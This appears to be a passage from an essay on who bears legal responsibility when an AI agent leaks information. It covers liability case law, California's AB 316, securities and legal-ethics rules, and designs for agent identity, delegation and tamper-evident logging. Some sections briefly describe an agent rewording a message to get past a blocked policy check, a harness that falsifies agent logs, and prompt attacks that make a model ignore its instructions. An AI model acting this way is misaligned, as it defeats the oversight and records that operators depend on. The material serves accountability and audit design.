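After the trial, Barrett feared that every defendant in a computer case would now blame an untraceable Trojan. Brenner and colleagues suggested that the defence might work only while the public was unfamiliar with computers. Ten years later, Steel (2014), in *Technical Soddi Defenses*, reviewed American cases and found no published acquittal in a criminal case where this was the main defence. Juries do not write opinions when they acquit, so the search may have missed some acquittals. Still, the many acquittals Barrett had feared apparently did not follow, at least in the United States.

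Forensic work could defeat the defence even when the computer contained malware. Matthew Bandy, a 16-year-old in Arizona, faced child pornography charges, and a defence expert found what she believed was a Trojan. A later examination showed that the malware had arrived after the offences and could not have secretly downloaded the images. Bandy pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. In another case, the court refused to let an expert testify about a possible hacker because the theory was only speculation.

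The defence did better when the prosecution's work was poor. A jury convicted Julie Amero, a substitute teacher in Connecticut, because pornographic advertisements had appeared on a classroom computer in front of her pupils. Independent experts later found that the computer had adware, which opens advertisements by itself, and that the prosecution's expert had given wrong testimony. A court threw out the conviction, and Amero pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct. The excuse was largely true in her case, but the jury never heard it because the trial court had excluded the malware theory. Rules that make such a defence harder to raise can therefore hurt innocent people.

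An acquittal or a dropped charge doesn't protect anyone's job, either. Massachusetts prosecutors dropped their case against Michael Fiola, a state employee whose work laptop contained both child pornography and malware, but his employer dismissed him. Like that employer, the pump company's directors can act on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs.

Steel found one kind of civil case in which the defence was "wildly successful". Copyright owners had sued large numbers of unnamed people for sharing files, and defendants could reply that a stranger might have used their unsecured wireless connection. An internet connection often serves a whole household and anyone within range, so copyright owners may not be able to meet even the lower civil standard of proof, which requires showing that the account holder more likely than not shared the file.

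A shared sales mailbox creates the same problem if the plaintiff has to prove which user sent the price list. She can avoid that problem by suing the company for failing to protect the information, because such a claim may succeed whether the manager, a junior colleague or the agent sent it.

### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada tested whether a company can disown what its software tells an outsider, although it involved bad advice rather than a leak. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its answer linked to a page on the same site that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied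 in time, and got no refund. An airline employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to establish five things:

1. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. It gave information that was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
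3. It did so negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the information.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Rivers found all five and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. Meta later made a similar argument about its engineer, but an airline customer has fewer ways to check than an engineer.

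Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers summarized this position as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The decision is famous for the idea of the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and a California Senate committee later quoted a BBC article that wrongly attributed Rivers's wording to the airline.

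The airline therefore did not explicitly make the autonomy excuse. It offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked and did not argue that the error was unforeseeable. The ruling also comes from a small-claims tribunal, where the passenger had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline. For these reasons, the ruling is not a full test of the excuse.

Its reasoning is still hard for a company to escape. If the pump company's agent writes to a buyer from the sales mailbox, the message is the company's, whether a person or a program wrote it. Whether the company was careless is a separate question. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he inferred this without asking how the airline had tested it. A company that presented test results would at least have given him evidence to consider.

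The decision also doesn't settle who should bear the blame inside a company. Moffatt only needed the airline to pay, and nobody asked which employee had set up the chatbot.

### What AB 316 forbids

California's legislators wanted to rule out the excuse before any court accepted it. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, and added one short section to the state's Civil Code. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* has three clauses.

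Clause (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with varying autonomy, that can work out from its input "how to generate outputs" that affect the physical or virtual world. A mail agent that answers a question with an attachment plainly fits, as do much simpler systems. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the bill analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the definition would cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models.

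Clause (b) applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the person suing. They may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In the price-list case, this could include the maker of the underlying model, a firm that adapted it for sales work, the pump company and the manager. The ban applies only to civil suits, so the manager could still make this argument in a criminal trial or to her directors.

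Under clause (c), a defendant may still raise any other defence, including with evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". An AI agent is neither a person nor a legal entity, so the defendant cannot use this clause to assign it a share of the fault. Some mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues did assign the agent a share, but a California court should not give jurors that option.

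Suppose the leaked price list included a Californian customer's private discount, and the customer sues the pump company. On a plain reading, the clauses would together affect the company's possible arguments as follows.

| The company's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to send the file, so the company is not liable | Barred by clause (b) |
| Nobody could have known about the software flaw that opened the locked folder | Allowed, as evidence on foreseeability |
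| The buyer already knew the discount from somebody else | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
| The supplier of the file-sharing software sold a faulty product | Allowed, as evidence of another's fault |
| The manager ignored the company's rules on access | Allowed as evidence, though employers usually have to pay for what employees do carelessly at work |

### Whether the ban was needed

Supporters argued that the courts would take too long to reach the right answer. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's two sponsors, pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product rules as a corner shop. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy presented the bill as a small step, since plaintiffs would find it no easier to prove their case.

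The industry group TechNet, by contrast, argued that the bill would impose strict liability, meaning that defendants would have to pay even if they had done nothing wrong. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that the bill restricted defendants' arguments even though no one had yet settled when plaintiffs could sue, and said that this would discourage investment.

The objection about strict liability was weak even against the original bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that plaintiffs still had to prove every element of their claim and defendants could still rebut their evidence. But the first version did not state this explicitly. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that judges might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The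 Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that an amendment on September 2, 2025 added protection for such evidence. Clause (c) now names the same three subjects as the opponents' letter. The Assembly approved the amended bill 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*.

A better objection is that the ban may not change much. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had tried to blame the AI system instead of the company. Legislative staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and the Assembly privacy committee's staff thought it unlikely to succeed in California anyway. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the last analysis before the final vote, calls the bill "largely preemptive". If courts would have rejected the excuse anyway, the law mainly saves plaintiffs the cost of arguing about it. That helps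 plaintiffs, particularly those with little money, but much less than a law making companies pay for whatever their agents do.

### "Nobody could have foreseen this"

Clause (c) still seems to allow much the same excuse. The company may not argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

Defendants can probably still argue that an AI acted unforeseeably. In the Assembly's last analysis, staff called this argument "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose", but the Assembly privacy committee had already quoted that sentence in May 2025, almost four months before the amendment that added clause (c). Staff also noted in the last analysis that defendants may present evidence about foreseeability. If a court had to choose, it would normally follow the words of the statute over an outdated sentence in a staff analysis.

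How much it helps depends on whether foreseeing the kind of harm is enough. The Assembly's staff imagine a company, XYZ Corp., that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, it skips tests of how the software handles construction zones. A car then meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and injures a pedestrian. The staff consider this harm foreseeable because navigation software has to cope with closed roads, even though nobody at XYZ predicted that the car would speed up.

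If California's judges take the same approach to leaks, the manager who opened the whole drive cannot claim that the leak was a surprise, but the one who locked and tested the folder has a good argument that it was. If the court accepts that argument and nobody else was careless, the customer gets nothing, so AB 316 narrows the responsibility gap but does not close it.

A plaintiff can also test "nobody could have foreseen this" more easily than "the agent acted autonomously", which is a claim about the inner workings of software. Warnings from colleagues, earlier test results and news reports about other agents that leaked can all show what people could have known. As Gervais and Nay argued about criminal law, every published incident makes surprise less believable. A company that says in 2026 that it had no idea an agent might ignore an instruction will have to explain why it did not know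 about the Replit case and others.

Evidence is the weak point, because the customer has to prove that the company was careless, while the company holds most of the records of what it allowed the agent to do. AB 316 does not require anyone to keep those records.

Guidance from the courts will take time. No well-known ruling has applied the section yet, and the Children's Advocacy Institute put the median time for a Californian appeal alone at about a year and a half. The hardest disputes will probably be about causation. Under ordinary negligence law, an independent event can break the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. A company might claim that the agent's unexpected decision was such an event and present it as "evidence relevant to causation". That is the argument the section bars, in different words, and a judge who allowed it would leave clause (b) with almost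 no effect. But the company could properly blame an outsider who had tricked the agent with a hidden instruction.

The Assembly privacy committee's staff asked whether the owner of a "rogue" AI could argue that the AI had acted outside the scope of its duties, a defense that sometimes frees employers from liability for an employee's actions. An AI's owner would find it difficult to argue this without claiming that the AI had acted on its own, so clause (b) should block the defense in most cases.

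### The fault of others

A company that can't blame the agent may blame someone else. Clause (c) expressly allows evidence of other people's fault, which may be fair if a supplier sold a defective product or an employee broke a sensible rule. But it also allows a company to make a junior employee a moral crumple zone by pointing out that he could have stopped the agent and did not.

In 2026, California's legislature dealt with one version of this problem in AB 2575, a bill on AI systems that help clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The bill would protect a health worker's freedom to override the system. It would also prevent those who make or deploy the system from using the worker's choice as a defence when a patient sues over the system's output.

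Under the bill, if a nurse follows bad advice from a clinical AI system, the hospital could not defend itself by saying that she was free to ignore it. Meta used almost exactly that defense when it spoke about its engineer. But the bill covers only clinical systems, so it would not protect an employee in a sales office. Extending it to every job would also have a drawback. Sometimes the human really is at fault, as when a manager approves an email without reading it, and a general ban on the defense could prevent the court from considering that.

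### A leak to investors

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), an American securities rule, treats deliberate and accidental leaks differently. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted it in 2000 to stop listed companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. It covers disclosures to securities professionals, such as analysts and fund managers, and to shareholders likely to trade on what they hear. It would not normally cover the email to a rival's buyer.

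Suppose instead that the pump company is listed on a stock exchange and its investor-relations officer lets an AI agent answer analysts' questions. An analyst asks how the quarter is going, and the agent replies with unpublished sales figures.

The company's duty depends on whether the disclosure was intentional. The regulation counts a disclosure as intentional if the person who made it "knows, or is reckless in not knowing" that the information is both nonpublic and material, which roughly means important to investors. A company that intentionally discloses such information to one analyst must tell the public at the same moment, so publishing it afterward is too late. If the disclosure was not intentional, the company must publish the information promptly. The deadline is 24 hours after a senior official learns of the leak, or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange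 if that is later.

If the officer told the agent to send the figures, the company broke the rule the moment the email left. But if the agent sent them unasked, the company probably hasn't broken the rule yet and can still comply by publishing in time. An officer who wanted to favour one analyst would therefore have a strong reason to say that the agent acted unasked. The benefit is limited, though, because the company must still publish, and the analyst's head start may last only a day.

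It is less clear how the definition applies to an agent. It depends on what "the person making the disclosure" knew, and software is not a person. If that person is the officer, she may have known that the figures were secret without knowing that the agent was about to send them. The regulation's test of recklessness concerns the nature of the information, but she was careless about who could send it. A regulator could reasonably argue that someone who gives an agent secret figures and a way to contact analysts knows everything the definition requires. The officer could reply that she did not communicate anything, unlike the executive the rule was written for, who says too much on the telephone but knows that he is talking to someone.

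The deadline also gives the company a reason not to check closely for leaks. The 24 hours start only when a senior official learns of the leak, so a company that never reads its agent's outgoing mail may have longer to publish than one that checks it every evening.

A company can also benefit from blaming a person. Under the regulation, an employee does not speak for the company when she discloses information in breach of a duty of trust to it. If the officer betrayed the company for her own gain, her leak is not the company's violation, although she may face other charges. The company can defend itself by saying that the agent made a mistake or that the officer betrayed its trust. It has the most reason to deny that a senior person ordered the leak on its behalf, so investigators should check that possibility with particular care.

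### A lawyer's secrets

Lawyers have less to gain from the excuse. States base their rules of conduct for lawyers on the American Bar Association's model rules. Model Rule 1.6 forbids a lawyer to reveal information about a client's case without the client's consent, with some exceptions. It also requires the lawyer to make "reasonable efforts" to prevent accidental or unauthorised disclosure.

Suppose a law firm's agent emails the opposing side a memo stating the lowest settlement the client would accept. If the lawyer ordered this, she broke the first part of the rule. If she says the agent acted alone, that doesn't help her under the second part unless she can also describe what she did beforehand to prevent a leak. The same would be true if a secretary had typed the wrong address or a thief had taken a laptop.

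The official comment on the rule lists factors for judging those precautions, including how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak would be without further safeguards, and how much those safeguards would cost or get in the way of the lawyer's work. A client's lowest acceptable settlement is about as sensitive as client information gets, and requiring a person to approve outgoing attachments costs little. A lawyer who skipped that step would struggle to argue that her efforts were reasonable. If she had required approval and the memo still got out through a flaw nobody knew about, she would have complied with the rule even though the leak badly harmed her client.

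California law is worded more harshly, requiring a lawyer to preserve a client's secrets "at their own peril", in the words of BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 574*. Read literally, this would leave no room for any excuse. The bill would require lawyers who use generative AI to ensure that confidential information does not enter a public AI system. The legislature sent it to the governor in August 2026, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026). The bill targets lawyers who paste client files into public chatbots. If a private agent emailed a file to the wrong person, the older duty to preserve secrets would apply.

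### Which rules reward the excuse

The excuse helps most under rules that depend on what somebody knew or intended. It can defeat a criminal charge that requires intent, or give a company time to repair a breach of Regulation FD. Some civil claims, such as fraud, also require proof of intent. AB 316 may bar the manager from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but a plaintiff who accuses her of fraud still has to prove that she meant to deceive. The Assembly privacy committee's staff asked how claims that require intent would apply to harm by an AI, but did not answer the question.

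Blaming the agent helps an operator much less under rules about reasonable care, because a careful operator guards against an agent acting on its own. Evidence of precautions does help, so a manager who locked the folder would be in a better position than one who opened the whole drive. Strict liability would remove almost all of the incentive to blame the agent, since the operator would be liable either way. But it would treat both managers alike, and might discourage the careful one from locking the folder.

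Several of these rules may apply at once to a person who leaked on purpose, and a story that helps under one can hurt under another. To persuade a criminal jury that the agent could have sent the price list by itself, the manager would have to testify that the agent could open the secret file and write to anyone, and that nobody checked its messages. The customer's lawyer could then use that testimony to show that the manager and her company were negligent.

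## Records that show who instructed an agent

Before any legal rule can be applied to the price-list email, somebody has to establish which agent acted, who operated it, and whether a human directed the act. This is called attribution, and today it is often impossible. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine a company's agent that reads customer records and emails an outsider, who reports the next day that the message disclosed too much. They argue that with most agents now in use, nobody could say with confidence what had happened, whether it broke the company's rules, or who was responsible.

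Engineers have proposed three remedies that work best together: an identity for the agent that is separate from its user's, a signed statement of what the user allowed it to do, and a log of what people told it and what it then did.

### A separate identity for the agent

If the sales manager lets her agent log in with her password, the company's mail server records the same name whether she or the agent sends an email. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from NIST, the American standards agency, describes handing credentials to agents as a common pattern that creates "accountability gaps". It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, and linking them to the person or system that operates it.

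The identifier should distinguish between copies of the same agent. If the pump company runs several copies of its sales agent, perhaps only one received the manager's hint. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes IDs for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes how to link an agent to a legal identity without making that identity public. A buyer could then know that the agent has a verified operator, and learn the operator's name only if something goes wrong.

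Separate identities can backfire if the manager can use the agent's. Many agents log in with a key or token that works for anyone who has it, and NIST warns that people often leave these unprotected in configuration files. A manager who copied the agent's key could send the price list by hand, and the mail server would record the agent as the sender. That record would support her false excuse better than if she and the agent had shared a login. Credentials that expire quickly and require proof of a second secret, held only by the agent's software, make this impersonation harder. Somebody other than the manager should also administer the machine the agent runs on.

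### Signed delegation

An agent's identity shows who acted but not who allowed the action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes adding a signed record of the user's permission. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings.

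It relies on digital signatures. A person signs a document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the document since. In the price-list example, the design would work like this:

1. The manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for users. For a company this could be its own login system. The provider issues and signs a token, a small digital document, that identifies her.
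2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets a token of its own with a unique identifier and, if she likes, a description of its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a third token, the delegation token. It refers to the other two and lists what the agent may do. It also gives an expiry date or a way to check whether she has withdrawn her permission. It can include a summary of the agent's goal and an address where services can report what the agent does.
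4. The agent presents its tokens to a service it wants to use, such as the company's file server.
5. The server checks the manager's signature, confirms that the two identity tokens are valid and are the ones she referred to, and makes sure that the delegation is still in force and covers the request. If any check fails, it refuses.

Suppose she has allowed the agent to read only current prices. The server will then refuse its request for the autumn list. If she has instead signed a permission giving it access to the whole drive, her signature is good evidence of a careless set-up.

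South and colleagues warn against stating an agent's limits only in ordinary language, because a phrase like "sensitive data" is ambiguous and an attacker may get an AI model to ignore its instructions. They suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into exact permissions for named folders, and that the user then review those permissions. They acknowledge that the user may still miss an error in the translation.

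A delegation token also has two weaknesses as evidence. It identifies only the key that signed it, so a colleague at the manager's unlocked laptop could sign in her name. It also records only what the agent was allowed to do, so a manager who lets her agent email customers signs the same token whether or not she later orders a leak.

### What to record

Finding out what she asked for requires a log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to capture an agent's inputs, its use of tools, the results, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. For a leak, four kinds of entry matter most:

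- every prompt, word for word, with the identity of whoever sent it
- every edit to the agent's standing instructions, with its author and time
- every tool call, including details such as the recipient and the attached file
- every human approval, with exactly what the person approved

A record of edits to the agent's instructions would have helped in the MJ Rathbun case, where the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" was added. The details of tool calls are also easy to overlook. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits what it asked for and what came back. An investigator would know that the agent ran a query but not whether it involved any secrets.

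The log should also include failed attempts. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a human approves the second version. A log with only the approval and the final email would look orderly, while someone reading the complete log would have reason to ask whether somebody was trying to get around the check.

### Tamper-evident logs

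A log is poor evidence if the person under suspicion can edit it. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a slightly different text gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

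h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of text. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. The table shows a three-entry log before and after the manager rewrites the second entry as "Answer the buyer politely." The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Original entry | Original hash | Correct hash after the rewrite |
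|---|---|---|
| 1. A buyer asks about autumn prices | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. The manager writes, "Send the autumn list to this address." | a904 | 3b6d |
| 3. The agent emails the list to the buyer | e52f | 18c7 |

If she changes only the text, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 3b6d instead of the a904 in the log and knows that something is wrong. If she also replaces a904 with 3b6d, the third hash, e52f, no longer fits, because it was calculated using a904. She therefore has to replace e52f with 18c7 as well, and then the forged log passes the check.

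Her forgery fails only if somebody else already has a copy of e52f. An outside party must therefore hold the latest hash, from which the entries can't be read. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that logs every decision about an agent's tool calls, lets operators copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. Operators have to copy it often. If they do so at midnight and the price list goes out at ten in the evening, the manager has two hours to rewrite the entry.

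Who counts as an outside party depends on who is under suspicion. The company's IT department may be independent enough to hold the hash when the manager is under suspicion, but a customer who sues the company needs an auditor or another organisation to hold it. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log kept by the operator's own organisation still requires everyone else to trust the operator.

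A simple chain is slow to check, because showing that an early entry belongs in a log of a million means recalculating almost a million hashes. A tree-shaped log, or Merkle tree, is much faster to check. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. In a log with four entries, the company can prove that the third belongs by supplying that entry, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first two. An auditor uses these to recalculate the root and compares it with the copy held outside the company.

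Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries that is about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The company can therefore prove what one email's entry contained without showing anyone the other 999,999. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) mentions a tool, ProofTrail, that already provides such proofs for agents' tool calls.

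### Why an unaltered log may still be wrong

These methods show that nobody has changed a log since the software wrote it, but the software may have omitted something or written something false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by modifying a harness, the program that runs an agent, calls tools for it and writes its log. The modified harness falsified the log as it wrote it. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

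Logs can also be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, expects one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, its logs left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

Careful reading is a poor way to find such problems. When Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 logs, two AI models each detected about half of the alterations. A third model detected 85 percent but also wrongly flagged 42 percent of the unaltered logs. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37 percent of the alterations.

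A second record, which the researchers kept outside the harness, worked far better. It showed what passed between the harness and the model and which programs ran. By comparing it with the harness's logs, the researchers caught 64 of 66 alterations in one test and raised no false alarms about 84 unaltered logs. They fixed their rules before the test, so they couldn't have adjusted them to fit the results. The model provider's stored copies of the calls also matched the second record exactly, which suggests that an investigator could use a provider's copies when the operator kept no second record.

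For the price list, the obvious second record is the log of the company's mail gateway, the server that all outgoing email passes through. If the gateway recorded an email, leaving it out of the agent's log won't hide it, unless the manager can edit both logs.

### Records for the price-list email

If the agent has its own identity and its records are trustworthy, three of the records would usually be enough to tell the five explanations apart.

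| Explanation | Agent's access before the leak | What the manager told the agent | Sender, according to the mail gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable malfunction | Folder of unreleased prices locked | Nothing about unreleased prices | The agent |
| Careless set-up | Whole drive open, outgoing mail unchecked | Nothing about unreleased prices | The agent |
| Loose instruction | Probably open | "Get them comfortable with where our prices are going" | The agent |
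| Direct instruction | Probably open | "Send the autumn list to this address" | The agent |
| No agent involved | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | The manager |

The directors should check the gateway's records first, because they can quickly expose an outright lie. WorkOS similarly matched a researcher's records with its own logs, but could establish only whose agent had been in its systems. The pump company can establish more because it also has the instructions.

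To check who could open the folder, the directors need the history of its settings, since the manager could have locked it the morning after the leak. They also need the file server's log, which should show how the agent got in. If the manager really spent a day testing the lock, that log will contain a series of refused requests. Without these records, a careful manager would find it very hard to prove her care. The agent's log will not show whether a colleague had warned her about the open drive. A warning would make her reckless instead of negligent, and the directors would have to look for it in her mailbox.

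Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a similar case with invented records. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. Zhao restates this as a testable rule: before the agent sends an email with an attachment, a person must have approved a permission that names the recipient and contains the attachment's hash. A separate server issues the permissions, so the agent, that server and the mail gateway each write their own log.

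| Evidence about an email | Zhao's verdict |
|---|---|
| All three logs agree on the recipient and the file, and the server recorded a person's approval seconds earlier | Followed the rule |
| The agent's log has a click on a confirmation in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission | Broke the rule |
| The agent's log names no permission, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
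| The gateway recorded an email from the agent's account that is missing from the agent's log, although that log passes its integrity check | Undecidable |

The second email went to a press address, so it looks very much like a leak. The click doesn't count as approval because the agent's own software recorded it and it isn't tied to any permission. But Zhao stresses that the verdict doesn't establish what the user intended. The firm broke its rule, but somebody may still have wanted the press to have the document. The case of the last email can't be decided because a person could have sent it from the agent's account. To rule that out, the gateway would have to record which program sent the email as well as which account.

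### Spoken orders and hints

A manager who knows about the log can avoid typing an order by asking a junior colleague in person to have the agent send the list. He would then be worse off than if there were no log, because it would contain his name and his words, and he would have only his memory to counter her denial.

The company can reduce this danger by requiring the owner of a secret file to sign a permission before the file leaves. If the manager is responsible for the price list, the junior can't get the agent to send it until she signs. The manager could still avoid the company's systems by photographing the list with her own phone, but then there would be no email at the gateway for her to blame on the agent.

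Hints are a harder problem because the log preserves "Use your judgement", but honest managers write that every day too. The entries around it may help. For example, the agent may have asked whether to attach the autumn list and the manager answered, "You decide", or she may have skipped the agent's summary that week when she normally reads it. Such details can make an innocent reading less likely without ruling it out.

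Preventing a hint from working is more effective. If an agent needs a permission that names the file and the recipient before it can send out unreleased prices, a vague instruction isn't enough. The manager then has to give that permission openly or give up the leak. This protection covers only files marked as secret, and it may not catch an agent that retypes the prices in the body of an email.

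### Approvals and scapegoats

Requiring a human to approve the agent's emails creates a record of a decision, but also somebody to blame. Suppose the company makes a junior employee approve 300 emails a day on a screen that shows only the recipient and the subject line, and he approves the price list along with the rest. The log is now firm evidence against the person who had the least control over how the agent was set up, which makes him a moral crumple zone.

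Attackers who have stolen a password sometimes send its owner repeated login requests until the owner approves one to make them stop. Similarly, NIST warns that agents which constantly ask for permission train people to click "allow" without thinking, and that approvals then no longer provide the intended accountability. Zhao adds that even a properly recorded permission doesn't show what the approver understood.

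The log should record what the approver's screen showed, how long he had it open, how many other requests he handled that hour, and who designed the procedure. If he saw only a subject line and had three seconds to decide, most of the blame belongs to whoever gave him that job.

The company can also ask for approval less often. Zhao would let a person approve several documents for one recipient at once, and NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a user approves an agent's planned actions in advance. Either would give the junior time to read what he is approving, although he could still miss a wrong file in a long list.

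### Workers' privacy

A complete record of prompts would include much that has nothing to do with leaks, because employees ask agents about medical appointments, draft complaints about their bosses, and paste in customers' details. It would also contain the autumn price list, giving the company another copy to protect. Signed delegation reduces privacy too, because the identity provider can see which services each person's agent uses, as South and colleagues point out.

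The gateway can avoid some of this by storing an attachment's hash instead of the attachment, which is enough to show that the agent sent that exact file. *aiAuthZ* goes further. It encrypts the content of its entries and makes it unreadable after a set period. Its chain is calculated from hashes of the content, so it still passes its check when the content can no longer be read.

But erasing the content of prompts also erases the wording of any loose instruction, which may be the only evidence that someone gave it. No technical design removes this conflict, so the company has to choose how long to keep prompts. A sensible compromise would be to keep them for months instead of years, require a second person's consent for access, and log each time someone reads them.

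### When the log is missing

Rathbun's operator deleted the machine that probably held the messages between them, and nobody can now check the operator's story. Zhao would call this case undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. That is right for an audit, because a missing record of an approval doesn't show that nobody approved. But as a general rule, it would reward people for losing logs. A manager who knows the log contains her order would do better to delete it and accept a reprimand for bad record-keeping.

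A missing log is more suspicious when innocent people rarely lose theirs. Suppose that 5 percent of leaks through agents are deliberate, as assumed earlier, and that half of deliberate leakers destroy the log, while only 2 percent of other operators lose theirs. A missing log then multiplies the odds of a deliberate leak by 25 and raises the probability from 5 to 57 percent. But if hardly anyone keeps a proper log, its absence is almost no evidence of a deliberate leak.

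If the manager was supposed to keep the log, had control over it and cannot produce it, the directors could fairly presume that her set-up was careless unless she shows otherwise. They should infer that she ordered the leak only if there is evidence that she destroyed the log on purpose. American federal courts treat lost electronic records similarly. A judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them.

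The presumption should fall on whoever controlled the log, which is normally the company when a customer sues. It should not fall on a junior employee who had no say in what the software recorded, or on a manager whose log the IT department lost while moving it to new storage. It also should not apply in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove guilt.

Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions before they happened and recording them in a tamper-evident log added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, though operators may still object that proper logging is too expensive. The researchers could also partly reconstruct who was responsible when ordinary logs were missing. Investigators who lack those logs should therefore look for other traces, such as the gateway's log or the model provider's copies, before they presume anything.

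### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act will make some logging compulsory, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and *Article 26* places the same duty on organisations that use the systems. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

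None of these duties applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to start. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the changes.

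An agent that answers a sales mailbox would normally not be high-risk, so the pump company could probably go without these logs even after 2027. An agent that screens job applicants would be covered, but its logs might still not show who instructed it. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must identify the people who verified the results. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the article does not require tamper-evident methods. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not capture how people delegated work to a system and supervised it.

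### Standards and adoption in 2026

Technical standards may settle some questions that the law leaves open, but the main ones are unfinished. Zhao reports that in September 2026 an international standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, was a final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

Work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST, asked the public how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how to tie those actions back to human authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, as Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports. NIST has published a summary of them but no practical guide, and the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity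 and Authorization*, still asks for comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI".)

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a draft called AIMS that combines existing identity standards for use with agents. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, a co-author of the draft argues that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." *AI Identity* (2026), however, finds that no technical standard covers delegation from beginning to end. Both can be right, since the necessary parts may exist even though no one has combined them yet.

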